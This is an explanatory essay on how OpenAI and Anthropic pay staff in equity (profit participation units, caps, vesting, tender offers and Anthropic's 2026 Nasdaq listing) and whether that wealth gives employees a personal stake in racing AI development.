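# Employee equity and share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic as a personal stake in racing

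## Why staff at a mission-driven lab might gain from speed

OpenAI and Anthropic are American AI developers, best known for the assistants ChatGPT and Claude. Both say they exist to benefit humanity and have written some version of that purpose into their legal documents. They also pay their staff partly in equity, which can be shares, options to buy shares, or rights to part of the profits. As the companies have grown, an ordinary employee's equity has become worth millions of dollars. It is less clear whether that wealth gives staff a personal reason to want AI developed faster.

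The worry is racing, which means developing or releasing AI faster than one would judge safe if no rival existed. A lab can move quickly without racing if it would have chosen the same pace without rivals. When it reorganised in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a competitive race that would make safety hard to prioritise. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic worried about leaders who put being first to market above everything else, including checking new models for catastrophic risks. A mission-driven lab is an AI developer whose legal documents put a public purpose beside or above profit. Both companies fit this definition, though OpenAI's legal form has changed twice.

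How much equity matters to the person holding it depends on valuation, vesting and liquidity. Valuation is the price of the whole company implied by the latest sale of its shares. If an investor pays $1 billion for 1% of a company, the valuation is $100 billion, and every employee's holding is repriced even if no employee has sold anything. Vesting is the schedule on which equity becomes the employee's own, and someone who resigns partway through usually loses the unvested part. Liquidity is the ability to turn equity into cash, which is easy for shares on a stock exchange but may be very hard for shares in a private company.

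### How OpenAI came to pay in equity

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with no owners to collect its profits. OpenAI (2015) promised in its launch statement to do research without needing to generate a financial return, and to create value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Donors had committed $1 billion.

In a May 2015 message to Musk, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman described a lab whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while its researchers would receive startup-like pay if the work succeeded. A month later he proposed giving the researchers stock in Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran. Their financial upside would be large but "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some of the conflict. Researchers paid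 this way would gain nothing financially from releasing a model early, because the value of their stock would depend on unrelated startups.

By February 2016, members of OpenAI's founding team had a salary of $275,000 plus 0.25% of Y Combinator stock. Musk had objected to the idea the previous November, writing that outside stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside. His email is too short to be sure of his reasoning, but he most likely wanted staff to gain from the lab's own success, which Altman had been trying to avoid.

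Rivals' pay strained the arrangement from the first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, was about to make the whole team large counteroffers. The next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore other bids. Two months later Greg Brockman, who ran engineering, described the market to Musk. OpenAI was offering new recruits $175,000 in salary and a $125,000 bonus. One candidate was already getting $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock that was still vesting, and another had $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. Unvested stock makes leaving expensive, because researchers forfeit it when they quit.

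Brockman's calculation also illustrates how much poor liquidity reduces the value of stock. New recruits could take their bonus in Y Combinator stock, but he expected that no one could sell it for eight years, and he discounted it by 20% for each year. Stock that would eventually be worth about $750,000 therefore counted as a bonus of $125,000.

High salaries narrowed the gap between OpenAI's pay and that of large tech companies. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, found from a tax filing that OpenAI had paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, but as a nonprofit it could not offer stock options, which Google and Facebook gave freely. Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers several times larger and that colleagues had done the same, so some of them clearly valued the mission enough to accept less pay. But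 Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI had recruited from Google and paid more than $800,000 in 2016, returned to Google after 11 months.

Pay contributed to the end of OpenAI's nonprofit form, but computers were the larger expense. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders concluded in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI published that account while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, so it is not neutral, but the emails published with it support the main point. In July 2017, Sutskever was already discussing hardware costs of up to $10 billion, which was more than anyone expected donors to give.

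In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap agreed in advance, which was 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it made the change to raise capital and to attract employees with "startup-like equity". Employees received profit participation units, which are rights to part of future profits rather than shares, so from then on a researcher's wealth depended on what the lab built.

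OpenAI wrote rules to manage the conflict between financial stakes in the company and its mission. Employees and investors signed paperwork accepting that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of principles, came first, even if their stakes lost some or all of their value. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes at one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors or staff might clash with the mission. These rules are sensible protections against a conflicted board, but they do little about conflicts among staff, because employees who accept that the mission may cost them money can still hope that it won't.

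The third form dates from 28 October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The old nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's whole board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation took 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft took roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. Those figures imply a valuation of about $500 billion. Every holder now owns the same conventional stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value, so the 2019 ceiling no longer applies. OpenAI again gave attracting and retaining talent as one of its reasons for the change.

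### Anthropic and the market for researchers

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. It has had shareholders from the beginning, so it never had to restructure to pay staff in equity. It too is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic argues that this legal form is too weak by itself. It permits directors to weigh the public interest, but shareholders, not the public, can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect most of its directors. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, points to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board. But by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*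 (loops, 2026), the Trust controlled four of the seven seats and had left one of them empty. That left three directors appointed by the Trust and three others, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

Anthropic's investors can also end the Trust and remove its directors with a large enough majority, according to an analysis by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Fried thinks this makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear removal will not push too far. This power also means the mission is protected only while shareholders tolerate the cost.

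Anthropic kept the Trust when it went public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, the Trust's directors hold a majority of board seats and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

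The safeguards at both companies have mostly covered the people at the top, through directors without stakes at OpenAI in 2019 and trustees without stakes at Anthropic. Altman holds no OpenAI equity either. The staff below them hold a great deal, largely because rivals are bidding for them, as in 2016 but with larger sums. Fortune (2025) reported that in the summer of 2025 technology companies were offering AI researchers multimillion-dollar pay, and that Meta put $14.3 billion into the startup Scale AI while hiring its chief executive. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee that year, about six times what Google paid before its own listing, after inflation, and the total equaled nearly half of OpenAI's revenue (Fore, 2026). Fore attributes this to the need to keep staff whom Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google were trying to poach. Anthropic recruits in the same market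 and faces the same bids. Paying in shares also lets a young company save its cash for computers.

### From pay to pace

The suspicion that equity makes staff race holds only if four claims are true: staff hold large stakes, those stakes gain value when the lab moves faster, staff can influence how fast it moves, and the money changes what they do.

The financial stakes for staff are large. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts employee holdings at about $232 billion at Anthropic's listing price, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains that this is a gross figure, built from outstanding options and from restricted stock units, which are promises of shares on conditions such as length of service. Holders of options must still pay to exercise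 them, and early recruits have far more than recent ones. The average also isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's $1.5 million, which is one year's pay rather than an accumulated holding. Even after heavy discounts for these factors, most people would call the sums life-changing.

Large stakes have already featured in a court argument about motive. The Gulf News headline *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* indicates that Brockman faced questions about his own holding during the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. The jury found against Musk, but that verdict does not settle how large stakes affect their holders' judgement.

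Employees' stakes plausibly gain value from speed, but this depends on the terms. A lab that releases a better model before its rivals can expect more customers, so investors will pay more for its shares, including those its staff hold. An OpenAI employee who had reached the ceiling on returns under the 2019 rules would have gained nothing from further growth, but the 2025 rules have no ceiling. Speed can also destroy value if it leads to an accident or a ban, and an employee who expects to sell next month will worry less about that than one who must hold for ten years.

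Staff have little formal influence. The Foundation and the Trust choose the directors, and the special voting shares that Anthropic created for employees count only on limited matters. Staff have more informal power. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and, as Gioino recounts, the board had to reverse its decision. Researchers whom rivals will pay millions to hire can do real damage by leaving. Staff used this power to support a popular chief executive, but it is much less certain that they would use it to influence the pace of development.

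The hardest claim to test is that the money changes what staff do, because they can have other reasons for wanting speed. In his first email to Musk about the project, in May 2015, Altman reasoned that if nobody could stop AI from being developed, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In February 2016 Musk warned Brockman that DeepMind would beat them unless they hired the best people in the world. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and nobody there had a share in its future profits. The emails are from founders writing mostly about recruitment, so they cannot show how ordinary staff would behave over the release of a risky model, but they do show that the founders wanted to get ahead of a rival before there was any equity.

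Anthropic makes a related argument more cautiously. It says that public benefit and commercial success align for most daily decisions, since safety research requires advanced models and advanced models require money. An employee who believes this will favour fast growth with or without shares, but owning shares makes it more comfortable to believe. Employees' behaviour at work may never show whether conviction or equity motivates them, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the money and the mission favoured different choices, or where the value of the equity changed and the mission did not.

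A tax on company profits might be one way to produce such a change, because investors who expect the company to keep less of its profit should pay less for its shares today, including those that staff hold. Would a tax lower the value of staff equity in this way, and would people with less money at stake be less inclined to race?

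## What a profit participation unit is, and what replaced it

The terms of an employee's equity affect how much they would lose from a tax on profits or gain from a successful launch. From 2019 until October 2025, OpenAI staff held profit participation units (PPUs), an unusual form of equity that well-informed accounts describe in different ways. They now hold ordinary stock, as Anthropic's staff do.

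A PPU was a right to part of any profits OpenAI chose to pay out, probably up to a limit. Holders did not own a piece of the business directly. According to an exit letter from OpenAI (2024), staff held units in Aestas Management Company, LLC. Each corresponded to a unit in a second company, Aestas, LLC, which had a claim on the cash OpenAI's business generated.

Most of the detail comes from the agreement that governed Aestas, LLC (2023), which Altman signed on behalf of its manager. According to a notice on the first page, the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to. OpenAI could put all its cash flow back into research and pay unit holders nothing, however well the business was doing. Holders also needed the company's consent to transfer a unit.

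### How a unit differed from other equity

A share is part-ownership of a company, and its holder benefits if someone buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. In *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, Raines emphasizes how this differs from a PPU, pointing out that Uber listed its shares without ever having made a profit, whereas a PPU in a company that never makes a profit is worthless unless its holder finds a buyer who expects one. This is true but exaggerates the difference, because Uber's shareholders also needed buyers who expected eventual profits.

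The more important difference was that nobody could list PPUs on an exchange. The Aestas agreement prohibited transfers through any established securities market, because such transfers could have turned the company into a "publicly traded partnership" under American tax law. Staff who wanted cash had to wait for OpenAI to organise a sale.

An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. If the fixed price is $10 and the share rises to $30, the option is worth $20, but if the share falls to $8, the option is not worth using. The employee also has to pay the fixed price to get the share. PPUs cost staff nothing and kept some of their value when the price fell. Restricted stock units (RSUs) also cost staff nothing, but an RSU eventually becomes a share, while a PPU remained a claim on profits.

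A profit participation unit most closely resembles a "profits interest", which some private companies organised like partnerships give to their staff. The grant often sets a threshold, and the holder shares only in the company's value above it. Suppose a company worth $100 million grants an employee a 1% profits interest with a threshold of $100 million. The employee would receive nothing if the company were sold at that value on the day of the grant. If a buyer later pays $150 million for the company, the employee receives 1% of the extra $50 million, or $500,000.

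Raines calls PPUs functionally similar to profits interests, but his account of how OpenAI priced them, which comes from the pay-data website Levels.fyi, suggests a difference. OpenAI told job candidates what their units were worth based on the latest price investors had paid staff in a tender offer, an organised sale at one set price. Every unit had the same value, regardless of when OpenAI had granted it. A $2 million grant of PPUs was therefore meant to be worth $2 million from the start, rather than to give its holder only a share of later growth.

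### Who was to be paid first

Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* puts the earliest investors and employees first in line for OpenAI's profits, up to their caps. Microsoft would then take most of the profits until it had recovered the $13 billion it invested, and would continue to receive a share until it reached its own cap. Raines puts Microsoft's share of future payouts at 49%, which may refer to this later stage.

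Sacra is a research firm reporting at second hand. The terms OpenAI published in 2019 confirm only that investors and employees would receive limited returns and that the nonprofit would own everything above those limits. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, likewise said in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had paid what it owed to investors and employees. On this view, staff equity was a bit like a very generous loan that the company could fully repay.

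Staff gained little from being near the front of the queue for profits while there were none to share. Raines cites an estimate that OpenAI was on course to lose as much as $5 billion in 2024. As late as 2025, according to VestedGrant's *The OpenAI PPU (Profit Participation Unit)*, OpenAI had not paid out profits to PPU holders on any scale. Staff made their money by selling units to investors, so their wealth depended on what investors believed about OpenAI's future profits. A rise in the valuation could make them rich while the company was losing billions.

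They also had to wait to sell. Under the Aestas agreement, only fully vested units could go into a tender offer, and the manager decided who could sell, when, how many units and at what price. OpenAI used this discretion to make staff wait two years before selling, according to the website Circlo, and the rule still applied in October 2025. Many people who had joined after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had their first chance to sell in the October 2025 tender offer.

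### The cap on growth

Suppose OpenAI granted an engineer units worth $2 million, with a cap of ten times their value at the time of the grant. The most the engineer could ever receive for them is $20 million. If the units tripled in value, the engineer would have $6 million, and if they grew tenfold, $20 million. If they grew fiftyfold they would be worth $100 million without the cap, but the engineer would still have $20 million and the other $80 million would belong to the nonprofit. Written as a formula, the payoff is

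G × min(g, 10)

where G is the value at grant, g is the number of times that value has grown, and "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets.

The engineer's payoff from a capped unit rises steadily with OpenAI's valuation until it reaches $20 million, then stays there. The payoff from an ordinary share keeps rising with the valuation. An option pays nothing until the share price passes the fixed price, after which its payoff rises without limit.

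An engineer whose units have reached the cap gains nothing from a higher valuation, and may lose nothing from a lower one. If the units have grown fiftyfold, they could lose four-fifths of their value and the engineer would still be due $20 million. But an engineer whose units have only just reached the cap would lose money from any fall.

Sources disagree widely on the cap for staff. VestedGrant uses a tenfold cap in its example. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* gives a limit of 100 times the original stake for both investors and employees, as does Sacra. On a $2 million grant, the maximum would be $20 million under the tenfold cap and $200 million under the hundredfold cap.

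OpenAI's announcement is the best guide, but it gives no figure for staff. OpenAI agreed the cap in advance with each "limited partner", a term that covered employees as well as investors. The hundredfold cap applied to the first round of investors, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Transformer and Sacra probably took the first investors' terms to apply to everyone. A tenfold cap for staff has been reported and fits OpenAI's stated plans better, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

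It is also unclear how a cap would have worked when staff sold their units. If the cap passed to the buyer, an old unit near its cap should have sold for less than a new one, because it had little growth left. But every unit reportedly had the same value. Perhaps the cap limited only what the seller could collect and did not pass to the buyer, or investors expected OpenAI to raise or remove it. Under the Aestas agreement, a unit's economic terms normally passed to the new owner, but the company could agree otherwise.

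### Whether the cap made staff want to sell early

Critics of the cap have argued that it encouraged short-term thinking. Staff who had reached it could only lose by keeping their units, so they would want to sell as soon as OpenAI let them and would stop caring about the company's long-term value. Some observers made this argument during the November 2023 board crisis, when they assumed that many employees had already reached a tenfold cap.

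Most employees probably had not. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* reports that the first investors bought in at a valuation of $1 billion, and that investors who arrived in 2021 had made 4.3 times their money at the $86 billion valuation planned for a sale in late 2023, which implies a 2021 valuation of about $20 billion. In early 2023, The Information reported a tender offer at roughly $27 billion, and VestedGrant gives $157 billion for October 2024. The table applies a tenfold cap to units from each of these dates. It assumes that units grew in value as fast as the company, but they would have grown more slowly because each new issue of units diluted the existing ones.

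| Units granted in | Valuation at grant | Growth by November 2023 (at $86 billion) | Growth by October 2025 (at $500 billion) | Valuation at which a tenfold cap is reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 86 times | 500 times | $10 billion |
| 2021 | $20 billion | 4.3 times | 25 times | $200 billion |
| Early 2023 | $27 billion | 3.2 times | 19 times | $270 billion |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | not yet granted | 3.2 times | $1.57 trillion |

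In November 2023, therefore, a tenfold cap would have affected only people with units from OpenAI's first years as a capped-profit company. OpenAI had about 100 employees in March 2019, about 400 at the time of the $27 billion sale, and 770 during the board crisis. Nearly half of those 770 had arrived within the previous year, and their units had at most roughly tripled in value. The argument became much stronger by October 2025, when the cap would have reached almost everyone who still held units from early 2023 or before.

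Even then, a cap would not have completely stopped long-serving staff from gaining. Under the Aestas agreement, OpenAI could issue an employee more units later, and each batch vested separately. If the cap was also measured from each batch's own starting value, an engineer whose first grant had reached its cap could still gain a lot from a later one.

People without a cap also have good reasons to sell early. Even without a cap, Raines would have wanted to sell because the profits might never come. In *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI*, wealth adviser Aspiriant warns staff about tying their income, unvested equity and savings to one company, a risk for any employee with a large stake. So early selling by OpenAI staff is weak evidence that the cap influenced them.

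The critics are probably right that staff who had reached the cap would want to sell, but this doesn't mean they would want OpenAI to race. While they waited for a sale, they had nothing to gain from a higher valuation and possibly a lot to lose if a scandal or an accident lowered it. Staff still below the cap had a reason to want a high price on the day of the sale, but they would have had the same reason with ordinary shares.

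### What happened to the units in October 2025

OpenAI converted PPUs into common stock when it restructured in October 2025, according to Aspiriant. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that OpenAI removed the profit caps at the same time. OpenAI's description of the new structure does not give the conversion rate, so it is unclear whether people who had passed their cap received the full value of their units or only the capped amount.

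An employee who held $20 million of stock after the restructuring would have $200 million if the share price then rose tenfold, while a holder at the old cap would have gained nothing. The nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the caps and received 26% of the company's shares. According to Transformer, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a fair price for that right would have left the nonprofit with more than half.

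The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares if the company meets a condition. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. New shares for the Foundation would leave every other holder with a slightly smaller part of the company, so the warrant could work as a weak version of the old cap. The staff payoff would keep rising past the tenfold mark, but less steeply. The size of this effect depends on the number of new shares, which OpenAI had not published when it announced the deal. OpenAI will not test the condition until 2040, so it is unlikely to matter much to an engineer who hopes to sell next year.

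The new stock also lacks the old warning that holders might never see any profit. But Delaware's attorney general secured terms that require OpenAI's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security, Transformer reported. The terms formally keep the value of staff shares out of the board's safety decisions, but they don't govern what staff recommend to the board.

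Aspiriant says that people hired since the restructuring often receive RSUs. The jobs website Built In still describes OpenAI's pay as centred on PPUs, which looks out of date. Advisers disagree about how the United States taxed sales of PPUs. Aspiriant says the proceeds typically counted as capital gains, while VestedGrant says OpenAI reported them as wages, which would mean a tax rate of about 45% for a high earner in California.

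### How much stock OpenAI pays, and how soon it vests

OpenAI's stock pay was already rising quickly while staff held PPUs. In 2023, Sacra estimated that technical staff earned at least $925,000 a year, about a third of it in cash, which leaves roughly $620,000 in equity. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that the company told investors its stock-based pay grew more than fivefold in the year before Meta's 2025 push to recruit its researchers. Fore reports average stock pay of $1.5 million per employee for 2025, which comes to about $6 billion for roughly 4,000 employees.

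Accounts from OpenAI's British subsidiary support a figure of this size. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports £168 million in share-based pay for an average of 110 staff, or about £1.5 million (roughly $2 million) each, on top of salaries averaging about £794,000. The subsidiary's total staff costs rose from £60.7 million in 2024 to £258 million in 2025. These averages can hide large differences between a sought-after researcher and someone in sales. They are also accounting costs, which companies usually spread over the years in which equity vests, so they don't measure what a typical employee could sell.

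Under the 2023 Aestas agreement, PPUs vested over four years, with a quarter vesting after the first year and the rest in equal monthly parts. If the price didn't change, an engineer with a $2 million grant would have received $500,000 of it after one year and about $42,000 a month for the next three years. An engineer who resigned after 11 months would have received none of the grant. Startups call this first-year wait a "cliff" and have used it for decades to discourage new recruits from leaving.

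Employees who left after the cliff could still lose their vested units. The company could buy out the units at fair market value whenever it chose, ending the leaver's share in later growth. It could also cancel them if the leaver refused to sign a release of legal claims, and this power caused a public dispute in 2024.

OpenAI removed its vesting cliff in December 2025, so new recruits start earning equity on their first day. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes the old wait as one year, while Built In describes it as six months. Both could be right if OpenAI had halved the wait before abolishing it. Walker attributes the change to competition for researchers. OpenAI seems to have decided that failing to hire talented people was a bigger risk than having someone leave after six months with a lot of money.

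The change has mixed effects on a new employee's independence. Someone who joins OpenAI and soon decides it is moving recklessly can now resign without losing everything they were promised. But they also have a financial stake in the company from the start, and most of their grant still depends on staying.

### Anthropic's ordinary stock

Anthropic never used anything like a PPU. Its staff hold options and RSUs for shares, with no cap on their profit, and when the company announced plans to go public, it proposed to sell its common stock. An Anthropic engineer whose shares had grown tenfold by 2023 would have kept gaining as the valuation rose, while an OpenAI engineer with a tenfold cap would have stopped gaining.

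Anthropic staff may also have more say over the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees cannot do this without the founders, who hold a special class of share. At OpenAI, a former employee who kept vested PPUs had a right to money but no vote.

Neither company's equity is now capped, so the main difference is how easily employees can sell it. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, a few weeks after the company filed its registration statement. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year, citing concerns about AI safety, though Ingham notes that critics suspect OpenAI's finances also played a part. OpenAI's employees still depend on the company to arrange their sales.

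## How tender offers and listings turn equity into cash

OpenAI restricts private sales of its equity, as Anthropic did before it listed. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, passed on Anthropic's warning against unapproved transfers. Such restrictions can cause hardship because, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), employees may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it to pay the bill. Both companies have dealt with this problem mainly through tender offers, and since November 2026 Anthropic's staff have also been able to sell their shares on the stock market.

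### A tender offer step by step

One example is OpenAI's December 2024 sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank, which *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (Goldman, 2024) described in detail. SoftBank agreed to pay $210 a unit, which matched the $157 billion valuation from OpenAI's funding round two months earlier. SoftBank had reportedly invested $500 million in that round. Employees did not negotiate the price and could either sell at $210 a unit or keep their units.

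OpenAI had more than 2,000 staff, but only about 400 current and former employees qualified because its usual vesting rules and two-year wait applied. Goldman's source called the equity restricted stock units, but OpenAI's staff held PPUs at the time.

Each person could sell up to $10 million and had until 24 December to decide how much. If people wanted to sell more than SoftBank would buy, OpenAI would give priority to current employees, who could all sell up to the full limit. Former employees would share whatever money remained, though OpenAI assured them that they could each sell at least $2 million.

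OpenAI valued the eligible equity at $2 billion, but SoftBank would buy at most $1.6 billion. If everyone had sold as much as possible, $400 million of equity would have gone unsold, all of it belonging to former employees. The eligible equity averaged $5 million for each of the 400 eligible people, so at most half of them can have reached the $10 million limit.

The company can change nearly all of these terms from one sale to the next. OpenAI loosened its rules for former employees in June 2024, after criticism that earlier sales had treated them worse than current employees. It later raised the limit per person to $30 million, and in 2026 it bought the equity itself. A sale can also take months. The Information reported that OpenAI's sale at a $27 billion valuation began in autumn 2022 and finished in early 2023.

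Employees who leave for a rival can still hold equity in the company they left. Goldman points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 to help found Anthropic, seemed to meet the conditions for selling any OpenAI equity they still owned. Anthropic declined to say whether any of its staff took part.

### The sales so far

By June 2026, OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years and its employees had received more than $9 billion, according to Wilson's summary of reporting by The Information. The 2024 and 2025 sales account for most of that, so the others must have been small by comparison. They include the sale, at an $86 billion valuation, that the New York investment firm Thrive Capital was leading when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

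The October 2025 sale was much larger. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of equity to outside investors. Reports from the time put the valuation at $500 billion, which matches the one implied by OpenAI's restructuring that month, though some later coverage gives about $400 billion.

The 600 sellers in OpenAI's $6.6 billion share sale received an average of $11 million each. About 75 of them, or one in eight, sold the maximum of $30 million, for a combined $2.25 billion, about a third of the total. The other 525 or so averaged about $8.3 million. Even that would be enough for most people to retire on, but most of OpenAI's staff received nothing from this sale. The company had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, and at most 15% of them sold shares, since some of the 600 sellers had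 already left.

Smalera argues that OpenAI chose the higher limit to keep the researchers rivals most wanted to hire, and that regular tender offers have become a form of pay. This is plausible, but Smalera works for Augment, which earns money from trading in private shares. Early employees would also have dominated the sale even if OpenAI had never thought about retention, because they had the largest holdings and had waited longest.

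In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of equity from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, as CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports. The sale was worth more than three-quarters of what staff had received in the previous five years. The valuation came from the March funding round, when investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before adding $122 billion in cash.

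SoftBank, an outside investor, risked its own money when it paid $210 a unit. When OpenAI buys the shares instead, it uses cash that it could have spent on computers, and no new investor has to agree that the price is right. The $7 billion was equivalent to nearly 6% of what OpenAI had raised in March. OpenAI's staff could sell at the March price in August even if outside investors had become less enthusiastic by then.

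Anthropic has held fewer sales. Wilson reports a first buyback in May 2025, after investors had valued the company at $58 billion. In February 2026 Anthropic launched a second sale at a $350 billion valuation. Gülen (2026), in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, expected it to total $5 billion to $6 billion. The funding round just before the sale had valued Anthropic at $380 billion, but that figure included the new investors' cash and the $350 billion apparently did not. If so, staff were getting the same price per share as the investors.

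Many Anthropic employees turned down the offer to sell their shares. According to the Bloomberg summary in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*, the sale fell short of the $6 billion that investors wanted to buy because employees were holding on to their shares ahead of the stock market listing. Smalera calls the sale "undersubscribed", though the shortage was of sellers rather than buyers. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO* reports that many buyers could not get the amount they wanted.

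Employees who waited to sell gained a lot. The sale finished in April, and in late May investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion before adding new money, up from $380 billion after February's round. That made each share worth about 2.4 times as much. An employee who turned down $10 million in April would have had stock worth about $24 million by the end of May.

These are the main sales for which details are public:

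| Company and date | Size | Valuation | Buyer | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | unknown | about $27 billion | outside investors | unknown |
| OpenAI, pending in November 2023 | unknown | $86 billion | investors led by Thrive Capital | unknown |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank | $10 million |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | outside investors | $30 million |
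| OpenAI, August 2026 | about $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI | unknown |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | unknown | about $58 billion | Anthropic | unknown |
| Anthropic, February to April 2026 | less than $6 billion | $350 billion | outside investors | unknown |
| Anthropic, listing on 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million staff shares at first, worth about $26 billion at $83 | about $1.5 trillion, counting all staff equity | anyone, through Nasdaq | 10% of holdings at first |

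### Anthropic's listing and lock-up

In a listing, banks buy shares at one fixed price and sell them to clients they choose. Anyone can then trade the shares on the exchange at prices that buyers and sellers agree on. Anthropic had suggested a price of $70 to $78, but investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, and Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 on 18 November.

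Almost all the money from the offering went to the company. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had sold 1.1 billion new shares for about $91.6 billion before fees, while existing holders had sold 23,648,646 shares. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million. Those sales account for all the shares sold by existing holders, so no other employee sold at the fixed price.

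The rest of the staff could sell once trading began, subject to a lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may sell none or only part of their holdings. Companies use lock-ups to prevent heavy selling from pushing down the share price. According to Novaknown and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Anthropic's final prospectus covers about 15.5 billion shares, including those obtainable through options, restricted stock units and convertible notes.

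Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that an earlier draft capped this at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. Employees may sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. The company releases the remaining 55% later, in stages roughly every two weeks after each earnings report.

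Larger shareholders can begin selling on 15 December, when up to 303 million shares come out of lock-up. Three more releases follow by 2 February 2027. The founders must wait about 180 days from the listing and may then sell 29% of their shares. Vesting is a separate restriction, so employees cannot sell unvested equity even when the lock-up would allow it.

An employee with Anthropic's average holding of $44 million would have about 530,000 shares at $83 each, assuming for simplicity that the whole holding was in vested shares. On 19 November the employee could sell 53,000 of them at the market price. At the first trade's price of $111.50, the sale would have brought in $5.9 million. At the 24 November closing price of $81.91, it would have brought in $4.3 million. By 2 December the shares had recovered to $111.78, according to Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*.

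Nobody outside the company knows how many employees sold, because ordinary employees do not have to report their trades. Trading volume doesn't settle the question either, since the 857 million shares that investors traded on the first day could have included all 315 million that staff and other insiders were able to sell.

Senior officers have to report their share sales. In *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Rao (2026), disclosed using options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each on 27 November and selling them the same day for about $90 to $92 each. The shares cost about $1.1 million and sold for $75.2 million, a gain of $74 million before tax. Rao still had options on another 12.6 million shares, worth more than $1.1 billion at that day's prices if they all vest.

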